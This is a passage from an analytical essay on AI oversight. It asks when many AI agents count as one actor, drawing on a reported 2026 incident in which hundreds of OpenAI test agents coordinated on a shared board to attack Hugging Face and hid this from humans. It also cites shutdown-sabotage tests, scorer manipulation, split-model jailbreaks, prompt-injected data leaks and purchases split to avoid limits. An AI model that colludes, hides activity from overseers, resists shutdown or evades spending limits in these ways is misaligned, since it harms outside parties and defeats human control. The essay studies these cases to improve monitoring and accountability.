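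Proximity separates the board users from the rest only if it is measured by what agents actually read. Most agents in the test could probably have opened the board, because it ran on an internal service that they shared. A score that gives less weight to places many agents can read would put any two of them below 0.0001, whether they had worked together for days or had never heard of each other. Even the personal mailboxes that some agents set up were open to everyone on the board.

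The most striking instance of common fate came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. They came from two batches with different starting times, and the investigators did not see agents discussing a time when many of their budgets would run out together. Wijk and colleagues think that something outside the group shut them down. If so, the simultaneous stop is no evidence that the agents were acting as one. Agents outside the group may have stopped too, since the investigators had transcripts only from agents that had used the board.

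Before that, the fates of the group's members had differed greatly because some had ended their own runs to get information for the others. A defender of Campbell could look instead at whether the group reached its goal, but most of the agents stopped before they could submit their work, and nobody knows whether they would have passed.

The pregnance criterion yields opposite results depending on whether one looks at OpenAI's plan for the test or at the messages. The plan was a list of runs with no connections between them, but the messages show teams, owners and chains of assignments, which changed from day to day. An overseer who relied on the plan would have made a splitting error.

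Internal diffusion, the spread of news or influence from one part to the rest, comes closest to locating the boundary. Early on 11 July, when about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack, one agent posted a breakthrough. Within hours, over 90 per cent were taking part. The difference between the 1,200 and the 700 therefore seems to reflect timing more than disagreement, because many of the other 500 were probably not running, or had not found the board, when participation rose.

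### A company and a single coordinator

Information about the board passed freely among 1,200 agents but hardly travelled within OpenAI, although the company looks like a unit on any organisation chart, and it barely reached the people who could have closed the board. On 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using an earlier improvised board. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced some unusual activity to agents that were using the test environment in the same way, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders still had not grasped the significance of the messages in early July. No agent told a human about the messages either.

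OpenAI also did not decide on the attack. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) write in *Deviant Machines* that no human directed it, although humans had built the environment, granted the access and set the tasks. OpenAI is by far the best established of the five candidates as an organisation, but the attack was not an act of the company in the way that a product release is.

PHASEONE[big] is harder to count than its single context and single task suggest. Wijk and colleagues at first thought that "PHASEONE" was a phase of some large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The agents called PHASEONE[big] an exact duplicate of PHASEONE10841. It had the same task and inherited the older agent's notes, so someone who counted by task and shared knowledge could treat the two as one actor that had moved to a bigger budget. But PHASEONE10841 kept running after the handover,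 made its own decisions, and later repeated some of the other agents' experiments. Its notes gave PHASEONE[big] a set of conclusions, much as a departing employee's notes would give a successor.

Memory could also fail within a single agent. When the system reset an agent's environment, the agent could lose its recent history, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had evidently written but didn't remember sending.

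### What the agents had in common before they met

Agents sometimes did the same thing without copying one another. On 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without seeing the first mailbox. About eight hours after that, a third agent made one, and within minutes a fourth looked at it and copied it.

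An observer who saw only the mailboxes would not know which agents had invented the idea and which had borrowed it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about the incident as a whole, arguing that finding the channel the agents used doesn't explain how they converged on it. The transcripts help because they record what each agent had read and how it reasoned before it acted, but most overseers would not have such records at hand.

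OpenAI's report identifies a common cause. The company trains its models to work with other agents through an official messaging tool. In rare cases during training, agents learned to leave notes for each other elsewhere when the tool was switched off, and the training reinforced this. The research model behind most of the attack was partly trained while earlier improvised boards existed. Each agent therefore probably started the test already inclined to look for others and join them.

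Similarity may also have made it easier for the agents to organise. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense, and suggest that they shared context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. In the same way, strangers who had all read the same manual could form a team faster than other strangers, but they would not be a team until they met.

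### Did the agents form a collective agent?

The users of the board met some of List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent. They could clearly act, and they had something like a common belief, since many of them wrongly thought that a grader would read the record of how they had reached their answers. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon 2026) treats this as a belief that agents acquired through one another's testimony. PHASEONE10841 passed it on in messages to PHASEONE[big], and it shaped days of work by agents that had never checked it.

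It is less clear that the goals belonged to the group. Wijk and colleagues had an AI helper classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring of the test | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Gaining shared resources or credentials | 66 |
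| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

They did not have time to check these classifications closely, but the pattern is plausible. The two most common motives could have led an agent to join the attack for the sake of its own task. If the classifications are right, one can explain much of the attack as the work of many agents seeking the same information. On List's view, that would count against treating the group as an agent.

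The sacrifices look like better evidence of a single will, but a little concern for others would be enough to explain them. Suppose that an agent has a chance $p$ of passing its own task, and that by giving up its run it could raise the chances of $N$ other agents by $\delta$ each. If it values another agent's success at $w$ times its own, it should volunteer when

$$w N \delta > p$$

An agent that believes it has spoiled its task might put $p$ at 0.02. If it could help 300 others by 0.01 each, it would volunteer if $w$ were above 0.007, so valuing another agent's success at less than a hundredth of its own can be enough. These numbers are invented, but some volunteers reasoned in a similar way. EARLY[big] had a very large budget left and was reluctant to lose it. It wrote "Sacrifice rational" after concluding, under pressure from other agents, that its own prospects might already be close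 to nothing.

The way the agents arranged the sacrifices also counts against a single will. A single agent could move its own resources around without recruiting anyone, pleading with them or waiting while they thought it over.

A one-agent model of the kind Jørgensen and colleagues propose would predict the agents' behavior fairly well on 11 July, when hundreds of them switched to the line of work that had just become most promising. It would do badly in other cases, such as when agents overwrote one another's files and made what PHASEONE[big] called "too many duplicate efforts." To test the model properly, someone would have to change the agents' circumstances and see whether its predictions held. That would be hard now because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model.

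The evidence for counting several agents as one is better for some of the small teams. When B disappeared, its teammates kept to a common plan, found a substitute and handed the job back afterwards, roughly what a single agent would have done. Nothing comparable happened across the whole board over several days. Lemieux and Abouzeid avoid the problem by counting incidents instead of actors. They define an incident as a documented departure from a rule by one agent "or by one coordinated set of agents", so they can count the attack once without claiming that a single agent carried it out.

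### Authority without a procedure

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that a real entity formed all the same. He distinguishes the message board, a place to store text, from "the Board", the social order that the agents created by using it. No one designed the Board. It outlasted individual agents, it had different roles, and its rules became reasons for what agents did. In what Grinbaum calls *self-transcendence*, individuals together produce an order that then constrains each of them as if it came from outside. KAM1196A's "We should obey collective" is one of his main examples. He claims that the Board had practical authority, meaning that agents treated its demands as reasons to act, but he does not claim that the demands were legitimate.

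Grinbaum also says the Board was not a corporate agent or a person, because its membership kept changing, its boundaries were porous, it had no unified procedure for making decisions, and there was no institution through which anyone could hold it responsible. He places it somewhere between a corporation and a statistical aggregate, and compares it with queues and markets, which constrain the people in them without deciding anything.

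The veto on the email supports both halves of his argument. The agent that had asked for consent treated the answer as binding, although it came from a single agent that held no office. If a different agent had read the request first, it might well have said yes. In the other case, an agent went ahead after 40 seconds of silence. Agents deferred to the Board, but what they were allowed to do depended on which agent happened to be reading it. The Board had customs that some agents followed some of the time, but no decision rules of the kind that Peter French found in corporations.

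The agents' actions are stronger evidence that they obeyed a collective than their statements are. One agent did not send an email it wanted to send, and D waited out a countdown before touching B's file. Talk of obeying a collective may prove little, because models learn words like "veto", "team" and "sacrifice" from human writing. Grinbaum accepts that they do, and that an agent's stated reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

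Simon reaches a similar conclusion from research on disasters, where people who lose their usual means of communication gather on whatever channel remains and improvise roles and rules there. He calls the agents' hierarchy "real but fragile" and thinks the agents are better described as a range of different responses than as a single actor. His agreement with Grinbaum is weaker support than it would be if they had studied the agents separately, because both rely heavily on Wijk and colleagues' report, and therefore on passages picked out largely by AI helpers.

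### From one rogue agent to a hive mind

Early coverage wrongly reported a single agent. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* described "an autonomous agent" that escaped from a test environment. After the August reports, Techzine's *700 OpenAI agents were behind the hacking incident at Hugging Face* corrected the idea of a single rogue agent and described a swarm, as did the Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks*.

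"Swarm" is a fair description if it means only that many agents were in contact. Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* goes further and describes "thousands" of agents forming a "hierarchical quasi-government", though the investigators counted about 1,200 on the board. Grinbaum also found the phrase "hive mind" in the press. A hive mind would presumably know what its parts know, but these agents often had to ask each other. Excluding files, questions and requests made up 27 per cent of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could sort by type, while holds, vetoes, assignments and other coordination made up about 5 per cent. The agents also used signatures to prove who was speaking, which they would not need if they shared one mind. The newsletter Forward Future is more accurate in comparing the board to a private chat that employees set up to discuss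 how to get their work done.

Grinbaum thinks some such simplification is unavoidable, because nobody can read tens of thousands of messages and a story needs a protagonist. His title refers to the *Book of the Watchers*, an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels plan a great sin. Their leader, Shemihazah, fears that the others will back out and he alone will be punished, so they all swear an oath on Mount Hermon. A "Hermon moment" is when people retell a group's slow growth as if it had begun with one such act. The board had no founding oath. Its first message was a request for help with one task, and some of the agents had already been using another board for about five hours.

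The same need for a story makes it tempting to blame one leader. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls PHASEONE[big] "the new boss" that assigned jobs across the swarm, then reports in the next sentence that about 700 agents joined the attack. A reader could easily conclude that the boss had ordered the attack.

PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments related to the attack, but the main coordinators were other agents, including JAN183411 and LILY. The search for a way into Hugging Face seems to have begun with a suggestion from PHASEONE10841. PHASEONE[big]'s share of all assignments fell from roughly 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July, the day the attack escalated. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own task, and it seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection.

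Grinbaum warns that blaming the whole Board instead, as a "rogue AI collective", may reduce scrutiny of the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents.

It would also be hard to show that the attack depended on any one coordinator. An AI helper ranked eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all of them had stopped by early on 12 July. Activity fell sharply, but the loss of these coordinators may not have been the reason, since hundreds of other agents had also stopped and the attack had produced little that the agents could use. By 13 July the remaining agents had a new coordinator, CDA23, which had introduced the signatures so that agents could tell whose HOLD or VETO they were obeying.

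## Which unit to monitor, authorise and stop

Most of an overseer's decisions can't wait until somebody has settled whether a set of agents is one actor, which nobody has done even for the OpenAI agents of July 2026. Nor do those decisions all need the same answer. Someone approving a payment has to know whose money the agents are spending, while someone fixing a fault has to know which agents have it. The right unit depends on the task, and so does the usefulness of Campbell's criteria for finding it:

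| Task | Unit | Criterion that helps to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The model, with the models and tools it will work with | Proximity |
| Granting permissions | Everything that acts for one principal | Pregnance, if the pattern records who started whom |
| Watching for coordination | All agents that could reach one another | Proximity, then internal diffusion |
| Stopping an agent | Whatever is pursuing the goal | None reliably |
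| Correcting a fault | Everything that contains the faulty part | Similarity, with common fate as a clue |

### Testing models together

Developers mostly test models one at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that this misses dangers that appear only when agents work together. Their clearest evidence is an experiment in which Jones and colleagues combined Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model jailbroken to disable its safeguards. An attacker can give the difficult but innocent-looking part of a job to the capable model and the openly harmful part to the weak one. Each model alone succeeded in producing vulnerable code less than 3 per cent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

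Two independent attempts, each with a 3 per cent chance of success, would produce at least one success only about 6 per cent of the time, so the pair did far better than the models' separate scores would suggest. A tester who examined the models one at a time could have passed both. Looking for similar models would not have led the tester to this pair either, since it was their differences that made them dangerous together.

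A model may also behave differently when it deals with another AI. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how certain prompts can manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 per cent of cases when it had been told the scorer was another language model, and never when it expected a human, so a test with only human scorers would have missed the behaviour. The researchers had supplied the idea in training, so the result doesn't show that models invent such attacks unaided.

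These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The reason for testing combinations still holds, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that single-agent tests cannot predict collusion or cascading failures.

There are too many combinations to test them all. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, even before varying the number of copies of each. Testers can use proximity to choose, and should start with the models and tools that a product will actually connect. Some of those will belong to competitors. Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to hinder joint tests, and suggest that governments could help arrange them.

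### Forty purchases under the limit

Suppose a company lets AI agents buy supplies and requires a manager's approval before any agent spends more than $10,000. An orchestrator divides a large order among 40 subagents, and each spends $9,000. None of them reaches the limit, so the company spends $360,000 without any manager seeing the order.

This is a splitting error, because the rule treats one plan to spend $360,000 as 40 unrelated small purchases. The orchestrator may have given each warehouse its own subagent without trying to avoid the limit. People sometimes split transactions on purpose. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report.

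The limit should apply to everything the orchestrator starts, directly or through other agents. An employee could still start 40 orchestrators, each with its own limit, so the safest unit for spending is usually the principal. The company doesn't have to decide whether the subagents form a collective agent, because they are all spending its money on the same order.

A common safeguard would not have prevented this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) states that permissions should narrow each time one agent passes authority to another. But if an orchestrator with a $10,000 limit authorises 40 subagents to spend $9,000 each, every handover follows that rule and the total is still $360,000, or 36 times the orchestrator's limit.

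What the company needs is a running total. If $x_i$ is what subagent $i$ spends and $L$ is the limit, the system should require approval unless

$$\sum_i x_i \le L$$

With $L$ at $10,000, the first purchase goes through and the second waits for a manager. But if all 40 subagents checked the total before any of them had paid, each would find the full $10,000 available. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that avoids this problem by reserving the money against both a per-transaction limit and a total limit before issuing a single-use credential.

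Campbell's criterion of pregnance, that the parts form a pattern, is useful here if the pattern is a record of which agent started which. Similarity doesn't help, because the subagents may run on several models and a stranger's agent may run on one of the same models. Enterprise Security Tech reports security guidance that organisations should treat every agent as a distinct identity with tightly limited privileges. That makes sense for deciding which files an agent may open, but it would be a mistake to count spending separately for each identity too.

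### Watching a whole population

To notice coordination, an overseer has to watch more agents than turn out to be involved. The overseer can use proximity to choose which agents to watch, and internal diffusion to identify which of them are passing information on.

Hammond and colleagues imagine a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot is meant to raise engagement or filter out content that users dislike, but together they steer users' political views. The records of a single bot would show it doing its job. Only someone who compared what users saw across all the bots over time could notice the drift. When they wrote, Hammond and colleagues knew of no real case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

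Common fate can also be a reason to investigate. If forty agents change their plans in the same minute, the cause may be a server fault, but checking takes little effort. A bigger obstacle is that no company sees the whole population. An overseer at Anthropic can read the records of a Claude orchestrator, but may have no access to those of the Qwen subagents the orchestrator uses.

### When ending a conversation is a shutdown

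Ending a conversation always stops an instance. Arbel and colleagues argue that whether it also stops the agent depends on which unit has the goals. An agent with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would make the goal less likely to be achieved. Arbel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." So an agent has a reason to avoid the end of a conversation only if that would leave nobody, or fewer agents, to pursue its goal.

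Suppose every instance of a model has the same goal for the world. If a user closes one conversation, thousands of other instances continue to pursue that goal, so the agent, if there is one, has lost very little. Now suppose each instance's only goal is to finish its own user's task. Closing the conversation then leaves nothing working towards that goal, so it is a shutdown. On this argument, ending one conversation is a shutdown only if the instance, and not the model, is the unit with the goals.

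An overseer can't take an instance's cooperation as a sign that the danger is over. If the model is the unit, an instance has little reason to resist being stopped, but stopping it achieves little. Stopping an instance works when the instance itself is the unit, but it then has more reason to resist.

Palisade Research tested whether models would interfere with their own shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held "the only copy of you" and that they would never run again, those that already resisted did so more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but the added words also made the shutdown sound more dramatic, which alone could have increased resistance. Researchers could test this better by telling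 the model that other copies exist and varying whether any of them has the same task. If resistance fell only when a copy had the same task, the model would seem to be resisting to get the task done rather than to preserve itself or its copies.

The question already affects company policy. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly because of safety risks from models that try to avoid shutdown. As Arbel and colleagues point out, this promise gives an agent a reason to accept shutdown only if what the company preserves shares the agent's goals. For example, preserving a model's weights does not finish the task that one instance was working on.

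An instance can also pass a goal to another agent without the whole model sharing it. If the instance writes its unfinished plan to a file and another agent takes over, stopping the first one changes little. To stop the work, an overseer has to stop every agent that has taken up the plan, including any subagents still running. Campbell's criteria don't identify those agents reliably, since they may look nothing like the first one and may never have run at the same time as it. The best check is to see afterwards whether the work has stopped.

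A continuing conversation also does not guarantee that the same character is still at work. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents whose software stopped repeating the instructions that set up their persona. The paper reports that they could keep responding in an apparently appropriate way while identifying themselves as Claude, the underlying model. Fifteen turns of earlier conversation were not enough to keep the persona in place. The study covered one family of models and one kind of software, so the problem may not be general. Still, an overseer who trusts an agent because of how its persona behaved earlier should check that the persona is still there.

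### Forty suspended instances

Suppose a company runs 40 instances of one model for 40 unrelated users. One instance sends a customer's private records to a stranger, and the company suspends all 40. An investigator later finds that the instance had followed an instruction hidden in a web page that none of the others had visited. Suspending the other 39 interrupted their users' work without preventing any harm. The company made a merging error by treating the instances' similarity as a reason to suspend them all.

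The same suspension could be right if the fault lies in the shared weights. For example, the model might tend to attach the wrong file whenever two customers have similar names. The other 39 instances would share this tendency, and some would eventually handle two customers called Anderson. The company should then stop all 39, or at least block them from sending files, until it has corrected the fault. As with the faulty update, it needn't assume that the instances ever acted together.

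To find out which case it faces, the company can repeat the task with new instances, with and without the suspicious web page. If the new instances leak records either way, the cause is probably the weights or something else all the instances share, such as their standing instructions. If they leak records only after reading the page, the model has a weakness, but the company may be able to block the page and leave all the agents running. If the fault is in a tool, the unit to correct is every agent that uses the tool, whatever model it runs on.

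Incident records can group cases in this way. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposes that when one system repeatedly harms the same population through the same failing, a database should list each case as a variant of a single incident. In the paper's example, a checkpoint system misidentifies Palestinians. Each misidentification gets its own variant number under the incident's number, so an engineer can look for one fault and an investigator can still find each case.

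### How sure an overseer has to be

An overseer will rarely know whether a set of agents acts as one. A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, shows how sure the overseer has to be. Let $p$ be the probability that the set acts as one, $M$ the harm from a merging error and $S$ the harm from a splitting error. Suppose a correct decision does no harm.

If the overseer treats the set as one, that is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)M$. If the overseer treats it as many, the expected cost is $pS$. Treating the set as one is therefore cheaper when

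$$(1-p)M < pS, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{M}{M+S}$$

When an alert prompts a staff member to look at a set of agents, a false alarm wastes an hour or so, but a missed conspiracy could be serious. If $M=20$ and $S=180$, the threshold is $20/200 = 0.1$. The values might be reversed for a sanction, such as banning every agent in the set from a service for a year, because a mistaken ban would hurt many unconnected users, while banning only the known culprit would still do some good. With $M=180$ and $S=20$, the threshold is 0.9.

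If the overseer puts $p$ at 0.4, the expected costs are:

| Decision | Threshold | Treat as one | Treat as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0.1 | 12 | 72 |
| Sanction | 0.9 | 108 | 8 |

The overseer should treat the set as one unit for the alert and as many for the sanction. These choices are consistent because the two rows use the same evidence and the same estimate of $p$, and differ only in the consequences of being wrong.

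The alert can also prompt staff to gather better evidence. Suppose they privately give one agent some news and watch whether the others act on it. If a set that acts as one would respond 80 per cent of the time, and an unconnected set 10 per cent of the time, a response raises $p$ from 0.4 to 0.84, which is still too low for the sanction. A second response, in an independent test with a different agent, would raise it to about 0.98.

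$p$ is meaningful only if "acts as one" has a definition that someone can check. The one-agent model that Jørgensen and colleagues propose would suffice, as long as the overseer specifies which changes the model must predict.

When the aim is to correct a fault, $p$ should instead be the probability that the other instances share it. Suppose suspending the 39 other instances for a day would cost their users $50 each, or $1,950 in total, and leaving a shared fault in place would cost $50,000. The company should then suspend them if the chance that they share the fault is above about 4 per cent. Suspending only their ability to send files could make a mistaken suspension less costly, which would lower the threshold.

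The rule assumes that each kind of error always does the same harm, but false alarms do more harm as they accumulate. An overseer who raised an alert about 1,000 sets, each with a $p$ of 0.11, should expect 890 false alarms, and staff might stop reading the alerts. The rule also doesn't account for how agents might respond. Agents that knew the threshold could use different names and styles to look less connected.

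### The records that make a unit visible

These decisions require records that distinguish the agents and show how they are related. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an identifier to each instance, which they define roughly as one user's chat session. The identifier would take the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. A company could use the system part to find every instance that may share a fault, and the whole identifier to stop a single instance.

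An ID would also carry or link to information such as past incidents and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. Chan and colleagues describe a user whose agent creates subagents, possibly at several companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each subagent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the subagents to the agent that created them, and then to the user.

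Agents need separate identifiers and links between them. If the 40 purchasing subagents had separate, unlinked identifiers, the company could stop any one of them but could not add up their spending. With one shared key, it could add up the spending but could not withdraw the key from one agent without stopping the rest. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures from early 2026 or before in which 45.6 per cent of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9 per cent treated them as independent identities.

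Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity, each useful for a different oversight task. Model identity covers the weights and helps an overseer correct a fault in them. Agent identity covers the instructions, persona and tools, which a tester needs to know. Workload identity identifies the running process, so an overseer can stop it. Delegated identity records whose authority an agent acts on, which matters for permissions. None of the four identifies a group of agents that have begun to coordinate, so an overseer has to infer the group from what its members exchange.

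That requires logs of communication. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample of the record to keep for each request from one agent to another. It includes the time, both agents' identifiers, the parent task, the authorisation, the outcome and a number that links the request to the larger job. Such a record would reveal the orchestrator behind the 40 purchases. It would not capture coordination through edits to a shared text file, so the overseer also needs to know which agents read and changed which files.

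By late 2026 companies had parts of such a system but no common standard for the whole. Payment schemes from Google, from OpenAI and Stripe, and from Visa cover purchases by agents. Google's ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction. But *AIP* (2026) found that when one agent delegates to another, the main protocols connecting agents to tools and to each other don't verify the first agent's authority, limit the second's or record the handover. Otsuka and colleagues likewise found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations.

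Governments were at an early stage too. In February 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed a demonstration project. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), and NIST followed it in October with a post on design principles. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the US government had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity across its agencies. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the proposed project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, the kind that an investigator of the home-network story would need to identify.

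Even with better standards, people could get around the records. Someone could attach a stolen ID to another agent, and an innocent user might be blamed, so Chan and colleagues warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. People who run a model on their own computers may not attach an ID. A user can also break the link between two instances by copying the text of one conversation into another. A company could look for such copies by comparing what a user's instances have read, but that means searching private conversations. Chan and colleagues suggest that such invasive measures may be appropriate only when the stakes are high.

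## Who answers for what a group of agents did

An investigator may be able to use an identifier to trace a harmful act to the user who started the agents, but that doesn't settle who should pay for the damage. Courts have long had to decide when one person must answer for what another did. Their rules depend on what the people involved agreed to, controlled or contributed to, and hardly ever on how much those people look like a group.

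### When the law joins people together

Criminal conspiracy depends on an agreement. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the US Supreme Court upheld Daniel Pinkerton's conviction for crimes that his brother Walter had committed in their illegal whisky business, some of them while Daniel was in prison. Daniel was guilty because the two had agreed on the scheme and Walter's crimes were a foreseeable part of it. They would also have met Campbell's criteria of similarity and proximity, as brothers who lived near each other, but the conviction did not depend on that.

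Employers are normally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, because employers direct that work and can train, supervise or dismiss the people who do it. This liability does not cover acts outside the scope of the job. Arbel and colleagues cite a 1995 California case in which a hospital was not liable on this ground for an employee's sexual assault. An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising someone, and the employee remains liable either way.

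Joint liability depends on contributing to the same harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The injured man couldn't show whose gun it came from, so the Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable unless one could prove the pellet wasn't his. If a friend had stood beside them in the same hunting jacket but had not fired, he would not have been liable.

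Corporate liability depends on registration. A registered company can own property and lose it in court. A court can also hold it responsible for its staff's misconduct even when nobody can identify the individual wrongdoer. This rule would be useful if one of seventeen Claudes had authorised a bad routing.

| Doctrine | What it requires | Who answers | Nearest of Campbell's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
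| Conspiracy | An agreement | Everyone who joined it | Internal diffusion, since messages can prove an agreement |
| Employer's liability | Control over the work | Employer and employee | Pregnance, if the pattern shows who directs whom |
| Joint liability | A wrongful contribution to one harm | Every contributor | None |
| Corporate liability | Registration, and an act on the company's behalf | The company | None |

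Campbell's criteria can at most supply leads about who is responsible. A paternity case in Brazil comes closest to making people liable for resembling each other. According to Arbel and colleagues, a court ordered both identical twins to pay child support because a DNA test could not show which was the father and neither would admit it. Even there, the likeness only explains why the court couldn't tell them apart. If one twin had admitted paternity, the other's identical genes would have been no reason to make him pay.

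### Wrongs by something that is not a person

Courts developed these doctrines for persons, and AI agents are not legal persons, so the agents of July 2026 could not be guilty of conspiracy, however clearly they agreed to attack Hugging Face. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling AI agents to follow the law with saying that "cows should follow the law". The agents' lack of legal duties also affects whether the people behind them are liable, because an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee has done one, and something without legal duties can't breach them.

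One solution is to ask whether a human who did what the agents did would have broken the law. O'Keefe calls this the Fictive Approach, and compares it with calling a king's act unlawful even though nobody can prosecute him. The approach requires no new legal category, but a jury might have to imagine a human who makes forty copies of himself, knows almost exactly what each is thinking, and then erases his own memory.

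O'Keefe prefers to give AI agents real legal duties without giving them rights. Courts could then find that an agent had committed a wrong and hold its principal liable, as an employer is liable for an employee. They could also develop rules for AI agents, including when several instances of the same or similar models count as one actor. He does not propose a rule for counting actors, though a court would need one to decide how many wrongs forty copies had committed.

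Someone whose files an agent deleted can sue the company that ran it for careless supervision, without claiming that the agent did anything unlawful. This narrows the gap in responsibility, but it is still hard to say who answers for the harm when the company was careful.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues think the law needs both thin identity, which ties an agent's act to a human principal, and thick identity, which picks out the AI unit with coherent goals so that a penalty will reach it. Thin identity resembles the rules that require banks to identify their customers so that the police can trace a payment to a person.

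Arbel and colleagues use the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage to show why thin identity is not enough. Making Walmart pay may be reasonable if a manager encouraged the attack or ignored warnings. Otherwise, only the employee knew it was coming, and the employee could have prevented it simply by not doing it. Arbel and colleagues think AI agents put their users in Walmart's position. In one experiment they cite, agents trained to trade stocks developed a scheme to push up a price and then sell, although no human had asked them to.

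The twins Anna and Betty show why a penalty has to fit the agents' goals. Suppose Betty can gain $10,000 by fraud, and a court takes $15,000 from each twin it punishes. These figures are invented. The table shows what the fraud is worth, in thousands of dollars, to whoever is deciding whether to commit it. The last column adds a case to the two that Arbel and colleagues discuss.

| Who pays | Betty cares only about herself | Either twin's success is enough | The twins share one purse |
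|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +10 | +10 | −5 |
| Betty | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Both | −5 | −5 | −20 |

If Betty cares only about herself, the court should punish only Betty. Punishing both sisters would deter her just as well, but it would also take $15,000 from Anna, who did nothing and may have had no way to stop her.

In the middle column, the twins care only about the better of their two results, so punishing only the guilty twin doesn't deter them. If Betty is punished, Anna is no worse off than before, and the twins have lost nothing they care about. Any chance of escaping detection makes the fraud worth trying, so a court has to punish both. AI instances working on the same task may be in this position.

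When the twins share their money, a court that can't tell them apart could still deter them by fining either one, because the fine would come out of the same funds.

### How an Algorithmic Corporation would work

Arbel and colleagues propose to give AI agents something like a shared purse. Their *Algorithmic Corporation*, or A-corp, is a company that people own and AIs run. It would work like this:

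1. People register the company and disclose that they own it. A sale of the company takes effect only when it appears in a public record.
2. The company gets a unique number and holds property in its own name, including the money that pays for its AIs' computing power. It can make contracts, sue and be sued.
3. An AI manager receives a secret digital key. Anything it signs with the key counts as the company's act.
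4. The manager issues limited digital certificates to other AIs. In the home-network story, one copy of Claude might inspect settings but not change them, another might spend up to $100, and the Qwen agents might only look at nearby routers and take notes.
5. Anyone who deals with one of these agents checks its certificate against a public registry. A request beyond the certificate's limits fails, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit.
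6. If a certified act does harm, the victim sues the company, which can't plead that a subagent exceeded its orders. The owners can lose what they invested. They can lose more if they gave the company too little money, mixed its funds with their own or ordered the wrong themselves.

Steps 1 and 6 provide thin identity, because the certificate can be traced to the company and the company to its owners. Nobody has to decide whether two instances are the same agent. A bank checks only that the certificate is valid, much as an office messaging system checks an employee's login without asking whether she is the same person as yesterday.

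Thick identity is supposed to follow from the manager's own interests. Arbel and colleagues imagine two instances of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul instance runs the company and gives the other full control, the other may spend the money on a ticket to Copenhagen. The Istanbul instance might therefore let the other only research car services to the airport, and give it more authority only if it proves reliable. The Copenhagen instance has a reason to accept these limits because it can't do anything without money and computing power.

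A manager could safely share control of the company with exact copies of itself if it wanted users to have help and didn't care which copy gave it. If it wanted to be the one who helped, it would keep control to itself. Agents with different goals could still do minor jobs in return for a small share of the company's resources. Agents that want the same things would therefore tend to control the company, even if outsiders never learned how many there were.

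Some managers will misjudge their colleagues. If two agents with opposing aims both had full control of a company, each would try to spend its money before the other did, and the company would soon be unable to pay for the computing power they run on. Arbel and colleagues expect such companies to fail and coherent ones to survive, as in ordinary business.

### Would penalties reach the agents?

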